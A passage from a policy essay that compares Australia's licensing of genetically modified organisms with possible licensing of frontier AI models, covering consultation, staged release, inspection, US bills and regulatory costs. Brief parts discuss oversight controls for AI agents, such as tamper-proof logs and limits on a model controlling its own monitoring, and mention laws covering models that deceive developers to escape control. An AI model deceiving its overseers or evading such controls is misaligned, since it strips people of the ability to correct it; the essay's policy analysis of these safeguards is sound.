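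The department argues that consultation should take place only when "it adds value", and that scrutiny should match the risk. Leaving out public consultation would also save time. The default limit would be 150 working days when the regulator consults governments, agencies and the committee, and 200 when it also consults the public. The longest limit, 400 days, would apply to releasing gene drive organisms, which pass a chosen piece of DNA to more of their offspring than normal inheritance would.

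The change would probably lose little for another trial of a familiar crop, because the submissions on recent canola trials mostly supported the plans or asked for clarification.

The exemption for therapeutic goods is harder to defend. DIR 198 was a small trial of a treatment, so under the exemption only the technical committee would have had to see the draft, even though the virus was not known to occur in Australia. The department points out that the medicines regulator already deals with risks to patients, but the main risk in DIR 198 was to pigs and other animals. Publishing the draft also let outsiders notice the problem with units before the decision. A better test would be whether the organism can spread beyond the patient, whatever its purpose.

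### What an AI regulator could publish

Comments would be most useful to an AI regulator on the questions that testing is least able to answer. For Banksia, the imaginary hacking model, that question was how a typical hospital would respond to an attack. Hospital security staff could say how long repairs take and which old machines nobody can update. They would need to see the scenario, but not the attack itself.

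| Part of the assessment | What to publish | What to hold back | Reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its proposed use | Its purpose, its users and the form of access | Training methods | Competitors could copy them |
| Harm scenarios | Each chain of events in general terms | Working attack plans | Criminals could follow them |
| Tests | What each test measures, the score and the pass mark | The questions | Developers could train models on them |
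| Safeguards | Their type, and how often testers got past them | The methods that worked | Attackers could reuse them |
| Flaws the model has found | That they exist, and a date for fuller disclosure | The affected products, until repair | Attackers could strike first |
| Licence conditions | The conditions and the reasons for them | Details of how the company guards the weights | Thieves could look for gaps |

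Section 185 mainly protects an applicant's business, but most secrecy about AI would protect possible victims. An AI law would therefore need a separate security ground for withholding information, and the regulator rather than the company should decide when it applies. Otherwise a developer could withhold an embarrassing test result by calling it dangerous.

The regulator would also need to follow Australia's practice of considering the risks people raise, not how many people raise them. The office that handled InVigor could recognise eight standard letters among 531, but a campaign or a company can now have a language model write thousands of different ones.

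Many comments would concern jobs, copyright or the concentration of power. If the law limited the regulator to considering safety, the regulator should say so at the top of the notice, and legislators would have to deal with the other issues. Individual states could not easily copy the Australian crop moratoria, because people anywhere can use a hosted model over the internet.

### Comment periods and release schedules

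A six-week comment period is short for a crop that took ten years to develop, but long for a company that releases a new model every two or three months. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so a comment period could have run in that time without delaying the release. A company that now moves from final tests to release in a few weeks would have to delay the release to fit one in.

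An AI regulator could reduce the delay by consulting in two rounds, as happens with commercial crops. While a model is still in training, the regulator could ask the public which scenarios to consider. It could then publish the draft plan once the main test results arrive. If the model is much like its predecessor, two weeks might be enough for people to comment on the differences. A model with a new dangerous ability should have the full consultation period, much as the Australian proposal would keep public comment for novel organisms.

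The timing of consultation also depends on how the developer releases the model. The regulator could let a small group of users try a hosted model while comments were still arriving, but the comment period has to finish before a developer publishes a model's weights.

### Findings that nobody can open to comment

Suppose an unreleased model, during testing, finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The developer tells the government first, then announces the discovery without naming the algorithm or giving the method.

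A normal draft plan would have to explain a newly discovered cryptographic weakness so that people could judge the risk. Even naming the affected algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and replacing cryptography across the internet takes far longer than any comment period. The developer would be right to withhold the details, but the public would then have to rely on the developer's own account of how serious the discovery is.

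Outside experts can check a finding without publishing it. Australia already does something similar on a small scale when it shows a secret gene to its expert committee but not to the public.

A licensing law could require that kind of check. The developer would give the full finding to a small group of cleared specialists with no financial interest in the company, and the regulator would publish their names, their conclusion about its severity and a date for reviewing whether it should stay secret. The public could still comment on how quickly banks and hospitals can change their systems. The specialists would need that information, and attackers could do little with it.

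## Release in stages, licence conditions and inspection

After consultation, Australia's Gene Technology Regulator can usually license a limited release rather than ban an organism or allow it anywhere. Eleven of the twelve release licences issued in the year to June 2025 were for small, controlled trials, according to OGTR. The law doesn't require developers to complete every stage in order, but an application to sell a modified crop needs evidence of how the plant behaves outdoors, which developers usually collect through a trial.

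### Canola from the greenhouse to the market

Canola is hard to contain. Insects and wind carry its pollen, and its tiny seeds spill from machinery. Some seeds lie in the soil and sprout in later years as plants that farmers call volunteers. The seed company Monsanto has obtained Australian licences for several weedkiller-tolerant canolas, and three of these licences illustrate the stages of outdoor release.

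| Stage | Where the canola may grow | For how long | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse work | A certified plant facility, usually PC2 | Up to five years for each committee assessment | Pollen and seed stay inside; staff kill plants before disposal |
| Field trial (dicamba-tolerant canola) | At most 15 sites and 30 hectares in 2020, rising to 20 sites and 100 hectares in 2023 | Four years, plus monitoring after harvest | Distance from related crops; cleaning; no flowering volunteers |
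| Commercial growing (glyphosate-tolerant canola) | All canola-growing areas, with restrictions in some places | Until the licence ends | Reports to the regulator, but no isolation distance |
| GMO Register (an older glyphosate-tolerant canola) | Wherever state law allows | Indefinitely | Any listed on the Register |

OGTR's *Questions & Answers on licence DIR 164* (2018) describes the limits on the dicamba trial. Monsanto could choose sites from 140 local government areas in five states. The average site could cover two hectares in 2020 and five in 2023. The licence set this growth in advance, so Monsanto did not need new approval each year, but the regulator could intervene if an early season went badly. ISAAA's *Australia's GM Regulator Approves Field Trial of CSIRO's GM Canola* describes a much smaller trial, with at most three sites and two hectares, whose harvest may not enter food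 or animal feed.

The OGTR assessors concluded that the trial of dicamba-tolerant canola posed negligible risks. The licence still contained at least fifty numbered conditions, because that rating applied only to a trial of this size under these controls.

Canola trial licences typically require a gap of several hundred metres to a kilometre between the trial plants and any related crop, because less pollen travels that far. Workers clean seed off machinery before it leaves and clean the site after harvest. They then return at set intervals to destroy any plants that sprout from leftover seed, usually until the ground has stayed clear for at least a year. This can take longer than growing the crop. In July 2024, 23 of Australia's 31 trial sites for all crops were being monitored after harvest.

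At one of Monsanto's sites, eight volunteer plants flowered before anyone removed them, which broke a licence condition. Monsanto reported the breach to the regulator. The company's staff had destroyed the plants before they set seed, and the related crop within a kilometre had already finished flowering, so the pollen had little chance of fertilising anything. The regulator ordered more frequent checks and allowed only senior staff with written approval to carry them out.

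At the commercial stage, OGTR's *DIR 127* allows farmers to grow Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant canola in every canola district, subject to restrictions in some places. Thousands of farmers cannot each keep a kilometre of clear ground around their crop, so a commercial licence makes sense only if the regulator would accept some spread of the plant. In the year to June 2025, an older glyphosate-tolerant canola became the first large-scale field crop on the GMO Register, after more than 20 years under a commercial licence.

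### Changing or ending a licence

The regulator varied Monsanto's trial licence, OGTR's *Limited and controlled release of canola genetically modified for herbicide tolerance* (2018), five times between March 2022 and March 2024. The regulator can vary a licence at the holder's request or on its own initiative. Either way, it must be satisfied that the risks remain manageable, and it has 90 working days to decide on a request. The regulator can't turn a contained-use licence into a release licence by varying it, because that would bypass the consultation that a release requires.

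Most variations are minor. The office approved 471 in the year to June 2025. Of these, 422 were changes to facility certificates, which can be as small as a new room number, and only eight were changes to release licences.

Section 68 of the Gene Technology Act lets the regulator suspend or cancel a licence if the holder has broken a condition, committed an offence under the Act, obtained the licence improperly or ceased to be a suitable person. The regulator can also act when a new risk appears and the holder has no adequate plan for it, even if nobody has done anything wrong. The holder normally gets at least 30 days to respond, but the regulator can act immediately to avoid an imminent risk of death, serious injury or serious environmental damage.

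Cancelling a licence doesn't remove the plants from the ground, so the regulator can order the former holder to deal with them, or arrange the work and recover the cost. A holder who wants to give up a licence must first finish the cleaning and monitoring. A company therefore can't avoid checking for volunteer plants, which grow from leftover seed, by announcing that its trial is over.

### Who enforces the conditions

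The regulator is an independent official who answers directly to Parliament. Federal and state ministers oversee the scheme together, and the states have agreed to maintain matching laws, but no minister can tell the regulator how to decide an application. The regulator's independence has practical limits because the health department employs the regulator's staff and provides computers and accounts.

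The office had 54 staff in June 2025. It planned to spend A$9.8 million in 2026–27, up from A$8.3 million the year before, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Budgeted financial statements* (2026). OGTR's *Cost Recovery and Sustainable Funding of the Gene Technology Regulatory Scheme* (2026) describes this as the first increase in the office's base funding since 2002.

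An office this small can cover the country only because other people do much of the checking. An organisation must be accredited to carry out licensed work, and to be accredited it must have access to a properly staffed institutional biosafety committee. In June 2025 there were 221 accredited organisations. The office was overseeing 238 current licences, 66 for release and 172 for contained work, while biosafety committees had assessed 3,077 active low-risk projects, about 13 for every licence.

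The committees know the laboratories well, but they often work for the same employer as the scientists they check. The regulator also learns about low-risk projects late, because organisations have until 30 September after the end of the financial year in which a project was assessed to report it. A project assessed in early July can therefore go unreported for almost 15 months. That delay is tolerable for a familiar kind of mouse experiment, but an AI company could finish and replace a model in that time. Its committee might also be under pressure to approve work before a competitor did it. An AI committee would need outside members who could go straight to the regulator, and it would have to report within days.

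OGTR inspectors concentrate on the riskiest places. In the year to June 2025 they carried out four compliance inspections at Australia's five PC4 facilities and none at its 289 PC1 facilities. At that year's rate of 128 inspections, they would need 18 years to visit every certified facility once. They also visited 13 field trial sites, only one of which was growing or had grown canola. The annual report gives a total of 243 monitoring visits, but the categories listed beneath it add up to only 145, so it is hard to say how much inspection took place.

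A knowing or reckless breach of a licence condition carries the same prison terms as dealing with a GMO without permission. In practice the office relies on what it calls "cooperative compliance". It found breaches under nine licences that year and responded with reminders, retraining and closer monitoring. It opened no formal investigations and suspended facilities' certificates only at the holders' request.

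This leniency may encourage organisations to report their own breaches by easing the fear of prosecution. They made most of the 98 reports of possible breaches that the office received. Many of the breaches were minor, such as late notices and missing signatures. But one white clover trial missed 12 inspection deadlines, and the office makes too few visits to know how many such lapses go unreported. Cooperation works best when organisations have much more to lose by hiding a breach than by admitting it, so an AI regulator would need surprise inspections and a heavier penalty for concealment than for the original mistake.

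### Inspectors and checklists in the Select Agent Program

The US Federal Select Agent Program regulates anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Two federal agencies run it: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is responsible for human health, and another responsible for animals and plants. Before starting work, a laboratory must register, which involves FBI background checks, an inspection, and plans for security, safety and emergencies. Inspectors return when the registration is due for renewal every three years, and often visit unannounced in between. The registration is a licence, because officials can refuse it, and it covers research as well as finished products.

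*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) concludes that the programme has probably reduced risk. By 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten. By late 2021 it had also prevented about ten experiments in an especially hazardous category. These figures show that officials found unsafe work and stopped some of it, but not how many accidents they prevented. The view that registration is very effective came from interviews with three former CDC officials who had worked on the programme, so it should be given somewhat less weight.

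The programme uses its own inspectors rather than private auditors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that federal inspectors mostly know enough microbiology, but need continuing training and could use more outside advice on new research. They expect hiring to be harder for AI, because governments already struggle to recruit AI specialists. An office with the Australian regulator's budget couldn't outbid the companies it inspected for staff.

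Select Agent inspectors rely heavily on checklists. With a checklist, laboratories know exactly what they must do, and inspectors don't need to be leading researchers. Checklists work well when people understand both the danger and the remedy. But the programme's list of regulated pathogens covers those already known to be dangerous, so it can miss one that scientists have engineered to be more dangerous. Canada keeps a list too, but also requires a licence and a risk assessment for potentially dangerous work with new engineered pathogens. Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend a similar combination for AI. Where risk assessment is too unreliable, they suggest that governments may need to slow or pause development until the methods improve.

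Checklists could also help an AI regulator cope with its shortage of experts. A trained inspector with no research background can check that two people approved each copy of the weights, that the logs are complete and that the off switch works. The few specialists could then study what a new model can do, which a checklist written for the previous model cannot cover. But a company that knows the list in advance can fix the listed items and neglect everything else. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest updating lists often, keeping them private and inspecting without warning.

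### Four stages for a frontier model

A frontier model could move from internal use to open weights in stages, with a separate permission for each.

| Stage | Who can use the model | Conditions a licence could set | What the authority could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own AI agents | Limits on copies and tools; logs the agents can't change | The model's use, but not damage it has already done |
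| Vetted access | Approved organisations | Named users and purposes; prompt reports of failures | Any user's access |
| General hosted access | Anyone with an account | Gradual growth; monitoring; a deadline for cutting off attackers | Everyone's access, though customers may depend on the service |
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Only those the developer can meet before publishing | Nothing, once people have copies |

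Internal use needs its own permission because a company can get much of a model's value without selling it. If the law applied only to release, a developer that used its strongest model only internally would never need approval, and other systems could come to depend on the model's work before anyone outside the company had examined it. A licence for internal use could at first allow only a few copies, doing work that people can easily check, and require further approval before the company gave the model control of its own security or monitoring. The containment rules would cover ordinary scientific testing.

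Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations (vetted access) and Claude Fable 5.2 to the public (general access) on the same day in November 2026, so vetted use of Mythos was not a trial for Fable. The vetting separated users by purpose, whereas a field trial collects evidence before more people are exposed. An authority could have delayed Fable until Anthropic had reported on the first months of Mythos, although security professionals use a model differently from the public.

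A small trial is also poor at detecting rare failures. Suppose vetted users complete *n* independent sessions without a serious incident. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After 3,000 sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. If the public then ran ten million sessions a day, that rate would mean 10,000 serious incidents daily. Lowering the upper limit to one incident a day would take about 30 million incident-free sessions, more than a vetted trial is likely to provide. General access should therefore also grow in steps, as Monsanto's trial did when it expanded from 30 hectares to 100.

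None of this helps much once a developer publishes the weights. Seed left in the soil after a canola trial is where workers know to look, and it eventually sprouts or dies, whereas copies of a file can be anywhere and don't wear out. Cancelling the licence would bind only the developer, which no longer controls what people do with the copies. A court could make possession illegal, but officials would have to find the copies to enforce the ban, and many would be abroad.

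Permission to publish weights should therefore depend on evidence from the earlier stages, including tests in which experts try to remove the safeguards. The authority could also require a minimum period of hosted use before then. After publication, it can't rely on correcting its decision the way the Australian regulator did when it tightened the checks at Monsanto's site. Delaying publication is less useful if a comparable open model is already available or soon will be.

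### Proposed and existing American law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the policy publication Transformer, compares the three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before Congress in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and three states have already passed laws of their own.

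| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | Main requirements | Approval required first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval of advanced models | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | No, but officials could block a model |
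| FRONTIER Act | Proposed by Representative Lori Trahan | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No, but officials could block a model |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

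Only the MONITOR Act contains a true licence. A power to block a model is weaker, because the developer can release it unless officials object in time. Suppose developers finish 15 models in a year and the regulator has enough experts to examine only ten. Under a licensing law, the shortage would delay the developers of the other five, whereas under a blocking power it would expose the public to five unexamined models.

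The MONITOR Act's licence applies to release, so it would miss much of the risk from internal use. The SAFE AI Act would address more of that risk by placing government evaluators inside companies, and it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Combining its evaluators with the MONITOR Act's approval rule would come closer to the Australian scheme than either bill does alone.

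The state laws rely on developers disclosing their activity during or after it. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), by the trade publication The Paypers, reports that New York has opened registration for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Registration does not let officials refuse a model. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is small for a company of that size.

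The deadlines for reporting AI incidents are shorter than anything in the Australian system for low-risk work, but the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. California's SB 53 mostly covers events that involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. OpenAI's breach of Australia's Medicare portal had only minor direct effects and might well have fallen outside that definition. Monsanto had to report eight canola plants that harmed nobody. The Australian duty applies when someone breaks a condition, so the regulator can learn of a weakness before it causes an injury. AI law should use the same test, with shorter reports for small breaches.

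Illinois's law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can reveal whether a company followed its own safety framework, but developers release new models every few months, so a company could release and replace several between audits. Private auditors may be easier to find than equally skilled government inspectors, but those who depend on the company for future business have a reason to be lenient. The Select Agent Program avoids that problem by using government inspectors.

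### Constitutional limits on licensing weights

A US law requiring permission to publish weights would face a First Amendment objection that doesn't apply to canola seed. A developer could argue that a file of weights is speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing until an official approves.

The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the US government once restricted as a weapon. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to post his encryption program's source code online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges called the rule an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had wide discretion and no firm deadline for decisions. The court later withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government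 relaxed the rule before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding, though it remains influential.

Other courts gave the government more freedom to regulate code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), appeal judges held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may have good reason to regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not any idea it expressed.

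Weights look more like the DVD program than like Bernstein's code, because programmers read source code to learn how it works, but nobody learns an idea by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. But researchers do study weights with software, and publishing them lets other scientists check a developer's claims, so the argument for protection has some merit. The encryption cases don't settle whether weights are protected.

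A licensing law could improve its chances in court by basing refusals on measured abilities, such as breaking into networks, and never on the opinions in a model's output. It would also help to give officials a short deadline and let developers appeal quickly to a court. The Supreme Court required similar protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Australia's procedure for genetically modified organisms would be too slow, because a decision on a commercial release can take a year or more. Rules for internal use should be easier to defend, because they restrict how a company operates a machine rather than what it may publish.

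Inspections must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. Some closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, can be inspected without one, but courts might not extend this exception to a new industry. The same decision lets inspectors obtain a warrant under a neutral inspection plan, without evidence of a particular violation, so an AI inspector could still arrive unannounced with a warrant.

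## Risk tiers, the cost of approval and the pace of reform

Developers must pay for the tests and paperwork that licensing requires, and they earn nothing from the product while they wait for a decision. Seed companies have complained about the expense and the delay for decades. Several governments have responded by sorting GMO work into tiers, so that familiar work faces less scrutiny than new work.

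### What approval costs

The best-known cost figures come from a 2011 survey of six large seed and chemical companies, conducted by the consultancy Phillips McDougall for CropLife International, their trade federation. Bringing one new modified trait to market cost the companies $136 million on average, including the cost of getting permission to grow the crop in two countries and import it into at least five. Phillips and Williams (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs*, note that regulatory requirements accounted for $35.1 million of this, or 26%. Most of the rest went on finding useful genes and on breeding and testing plants, although some of that work also produced evidence for regulators.

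CropLife International paid for an update in 2022, for which the consultancy AgbioInvestor surveyed four companies. AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022) reports that the total cost had fallen by $21 million, but the time from discovery to market had grown from 13.1 years to 16.5. Regulation accounted for 37.6% of the cost, or about $43 million, and 51.1% of the time, or more than eight years. Regulatory costs had therefore risen by almost a quarter while the total fell.

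People often misquote these surveys. For example, *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology* (Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, 2025) cites the 2022 survey as showing that the cost of regulatory approval has passed $100 million, but that figure covers everything from the first laboratory work onwards, not just regulatory approval.

The companies that supplied the figures want lighter regulation, but independent estimates are not obviously lower. Phillips and Williams collected 49 estimates by economists, which averaged $7.8 million for one trait in one market. For seven markets, that comes to about $55 million, more than the industry claimed. This total overstates the cost, since a company can reuse much of its evidence from one country in the next. The estimates also range from $53,000 to $14.8 million, and those for non-food crops averaged about $400,000. ISAAA's *Cost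 of Developing a GM Crop Demystified* describes research on a blight-resistant potato which suggests that public institutions in developing countries can afford to release modified crops.

Delays in approval usually cost more than the required tests. In one study of modified crops for the Philippines, reviewed by Phillips and Williams, quadrupling the cash cost of approval cut a crop's expected net benefit by between 1% and 7% in most cases. A three-year delay cut it by 34% for an insect-resistant rice and by 93% for a virus-resistant tomato. Farmers and consumers bear much of this loss, so that part does not appear in a company's accounts.

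Regulators have explicitly rejected few if any modified crops on safety grounds, according to Phillips and Williams, but companies often don't apply in small markets. A company that earns $10 a year from each hectare planted with its maize would need 5,000 hectares planted every year for ten years to recover an approval cost of $500,000, which is about the lowest likely figure. Phillips and Williams estimate that at least 40 maize-growing countries are too small for an application to pay.

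### Whether the cost favoured large firms

Multinationals won about 90% of approvals in both Canada and Argentina, according to Lubieniechi and colleagues, who blame the cost of regulation. Of 147 Canadian applications, small and medium-sized firms made 15 and public plant breeders made one.

Takeovers are another explanation. Moss (2020) reports that larger firms bought about three-quarters of the small and medium-sized companies doing biotechnology research between 1985 and 2000, and that Monsanto acquired almost 40 biotechnology and seed firms in a later wave. The four largest seed firms more than doubled their market share between 1994 and 2009, to 54%. An expensive approval process gives a small firm a reason to sell to a big one, but so do patents, research costs and the need for a sales network. Heisey and Schimmelpfennig (2006), in *Regulation and the Structure of Biotechnology Industries*,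 judged that factors other than regulation were more likely to have caused the consolidation up to then.

Since 2015, officials in Argentina have decided case by case whether a gene-edited product counts as a GMO, and a product that contains no foreign gene generally does not. *Evolution of the Canadian regulatory system for plant biotechnology* (2026) reports that multinationals' share of submissions fell from 90% to 9% in the first five years, while the share from local companies and public institutions rose from 8% to 59%.

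The comparison has two weaknesses. First, *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020), which made an early version of it, compared edited products that developers had submitted for a ruling with GMOs that had completed the whole approval process. A university can afford to ask for a ruling on a plant it may never sell. Second, gene editing is cheaper than older methods, so it would have brought in small developers under any rules.

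Still, the rules greatly affect what a developer can afford. *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024) compares the cost of developing a gene-edited crop under GMO rules and under the rules for ordinary breeding. In one of its three cases, approval took five years and cost $9 million under GMO rules, compared with one year and $2 million under ordinary breeding rules. Across all three, GMO rules made development 63% to 76% more expensive and multiplied the yearly revenue needed to break even by about 2.5. Regulation probably strengthened the position of large firms, although it did not create it.

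### The dispute over Golden Rice

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind or kill young children. Swiss and German scientists developed the rice in the 1990s as a public good, and critics of GMO regulation treat its slow progress as the worst example of the harm delay can do. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade.

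Their estimate treats the rice as available from the early 2000s, which is doubtful. According to *From disagreements to dialogue* (2018), a review of the debate, the first version contained 1.6 micrograms of carotenoids per gram and the second up to 37. Sixty grams of the second version, weighed uncooked, would meet half of a person's daily need for vitamin A. The same benefit from the first version would take

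60 × 37 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 1,400 grams,

which is far more rice than a child can eat in a day. The developers published the second version only in 2005, and breeders then had to cross the trait into varieties that farmers wanted to grow. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who studied the project in the Philippines, argued in 2016 that poor results in field trials had held it up more than activists had. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, has blamed the rules for slowing the breeding itself, because each outdoor trial needed permission.

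Philippine regulators approved commercial growing of Golden Rice in 2021, but an appeal court revoked the permits in April 2024 after opponents sued. If the rice works as well in ordinary diets as its developers hope, some children have probably gone blind or died because of the regulatory system. Nobody can say how many, because no country has grown enough of the rice to find out.

Other estimates of the cost of delay depend on similar assumptions. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2017) calculates that delaying a modified cowpea by one year costs Nigerian consumers about $19 million, and delaying it by ten years costs them about $157 million. It assumes that the crop would otherwise have been introduced immediately.

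### What the safety record can prove

Modified crops have a good safety record. In 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the ones on sale were riskier to human health than conventional crops, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. CropLife Australia (2011) went further and said that farmers had grown biotech crops for 15 years "without a single incident". That claim is too strong if incidents include crops being found where they were not authorised.

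CropLife used the safety record to argue for lighter rules, while a supporter of licensing could use it to argue that the rules work. The record fits both arguments, because there would be no disasters if the crops were never dangerous or if regulators stopped or controlled the dangerous ones.

The record is also too short to rule out a modest danger. Imagine that licensing did nothing, and that one modified organism in 100 would cause serious harm once released. The chance of seeing no serious harm from the organisms covered by Australia's first 188 release licences would be

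0.99¹⁸⁸ ≈ 15%.

A clean record would therefore be unsurprising even then, and many of those licences covered only small trials.

Regulators can learn more by comparing similar organisms under different rules. Plant breeders have sold crops altered with radiation or chemicals for decades, mostly without a special licence and without any known disaster. That is decent evidence that a licence adds little safety for a familiar crop with a familiar trait, but it isn't evidence about a modified virus. A regulator should therefore relax its rules for one class of organism at a time, as tiering allows.

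### Australia's proposed tiers

Australia's current routes already form a rough set of tiers. The Australian Department of Health proposed a fuller set in January 2026.

| Proposed route | Examples | What happens before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Gene drive organisms; anything that fits no other route | The regulator assesses the risks and sets conditions |
| Permit | Field trials of familiar crops; trials of therapies that use well-known viruses unable to reproduce | The regulator checks the applicant; standard conditions apply |
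| Notifiable dealing, notice given beforehand | Sale of approved animal vaccines; import of modified grain for processing | The developer tells the regulator; another agency assesses the product |
| Notifiable dealing, notice given afterwards | Most of today's low-risk laboratory work | A biosafety committee assesses the work |
| Non-notifiable dealing | Today's exempt work; some treatments with modified human cells | Nothing |

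The permit is the main addition. At present the regulator writes a new risk plan for every canola trial, even though the conditions change little from one to the next. A permit would come with standard conditions on isolation distances, harvesting and later monitoring. The regulator would still check that the applicant was suitable, and a company that wanted to harvest its crop in a way those conditions didn't allow would have to apply for a licence.

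Some work, which the proposal calls designated dealings, would always need a licence, even if it matched the description of a lower tier. Designated dealings include work with gene drive organisms and with animals whose modification could make them produce an infectious agent. This guards against drafting mistakes, because a loosely worded class of low-risk animal work could otherwise include dangerous work.

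The proposal also divides the detail among three kinds of law. For a canola trial, the Act, which only Parliament can change, would create the permit. Regulations, which the government makes through the Federal Executive Council, would limit this class of permit to field trials of plant species the regulator had already authorised. The regulator's own rules would name the eligible species, exclude certain traits and set the isolation distances. The regulator could change a distance in response to new evidence, but could not use the rules to allow a gene drive organism under this class of permit.

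The time allowed for a licence decision would depend mostly on whom the regulator had to consult.

| Kind of licence application | Proposed limit in business days |
|---|---|
| No consultation | 90 |
| Technical committee only | 120 |
| Committee, states and federal agencies | 150 |
| Public as well, for a limited and controlled release | 150 |
| Public as well, for other releases | 200 |
| Gene drive organisms outside containment | 400 |

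Most applicants would wait no longer than they do now. The exceptions are gene drive releases, for which decisions could take more than a year and a half, and contained work with novel or high-risk organisms. The time limit for such contained work would rise from 90 days to 120, because the regulator already consults the committee on these cases and struggles to do so within 90.

CropLife Australia's *Proposed Amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* (2026) supports tiering in principle but objects that this version has too many routes. It argues that the mix of licences, permits and two kinds of dealing would complicate routine work, such as importing seed for breeding, without making it safer. It also objects that the department leaves too much to later rules, so companies can't tell which tier their products will fall into.

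CropLife represents companies that would gain from lighter regulation, but its complaint about the word "novel" is fair. The proposal never explains the word, even in its definition of a novel dealing. CropLife suggests borrowing the food code's definition of novel DNA, which depends on where inserted DNA came from. That definition is clear but would miss a plant that became weedier because a scientist switched off one of its own genes. CropLife's other suggestion, a test of how familiar regulators are with the organism, is better. The regulator could publish a list of familiar combinations of species and trait, so everyone would know which route applied.

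### Eight years without a bill

The review recommended tiering in 2018. Officials consulted the public on how to carry it out in 2019, and ministers chose the tiered model in 2021. Drafting began in 2022, and the department published a draft bill in September 2024. Consultation on the regulations opened in January 2026 and, after an extension, closed on 1 May. CropLife counts nine public consultations in all.

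By mid-2026 the government had not introduced the Bill. The health department's *Proposed amendments to the Gene Technology Regulations 2001* lists the remaining steps, which include finishing the draft and getting approval from the gene technology ministers of every Australian government. The new system would start 12 months after the Bill passed, so even if Parliament had passed it on the day the last consultation closed, the new tiers would have begun more than eight years after the review reported.

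The delay in reform has frustrated companies but has probably not endangered anyone, because the old rules remain in force and are mostly stricter than the new ones would be. An outdated AI law could instead be too lax, because a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

### Reforms elsewhere

Other governments have concentrated on gene editing. In England, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts plants and animals from GMO rules if their changes could have arisen through traditional breeding. The regulations implementing it for plants took effect in November 2025. Developers must still notify the government of field trials and get confirmation that a plant qualifies before they sell it.

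Negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament agreed on a text on new genomic techniques in December 2025, more than two years after the Commission proposed it. It exempts plants equivalent to conventional ones from most GMO rules, unless they were edited to tolerate weedkillers. *Enabling Genome Editing for Enhanced Agricultural Sustainability* (2022) cites a survey in which the EU's strict approach deterred plant breeding companies of every size from investing, and larger ones moved research abroad. Small firms can't relocate as easily, so regulation can favour big firms in this way too.

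New Zealand's government introduced a Gene Technology Bill in December 2024. The bill, partly modelled on Australia's Act, would create a single regulator and tiers based on risk. A parliamentary committee reported on it in October 2025.

The United States reformed its rules faster, but a court reversed the reform. In 2020 the Department of Agriculture adopted the SECURE rule, which exempted plants with certain simple changes that conventional breeders could also have made. In December 2024 a federal judge vacated the whole rule, partly because the department had not properly justified the exemptions. The older regulations returned, and developers who had planned around the exemptions immediately lost them. An agency that can change its own rules quickly still has to justify the changes well enough to withstand a legal challenge.

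### What an AI regulator should be able to change

AI law could use Australia's three layers, with the details that date fastest in the regulator's hands.

| Kind of law | Who can change it | What it would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The legislature | The law's purpose; offences and penalties; activities that always need a licence |
| Regulations | Ministers | The tiers; the range within which the compute threshold can move |
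| Rules | The regulator | The exact threshold; required tests and pass marks; security standards; standard conditions |

If the regulations had let the regulator set the compute threshold anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, it could have lowered the threshold within weeks of Anthropic disclosing that it had trained some frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶. Without that power, it would have had to wait for a new law.

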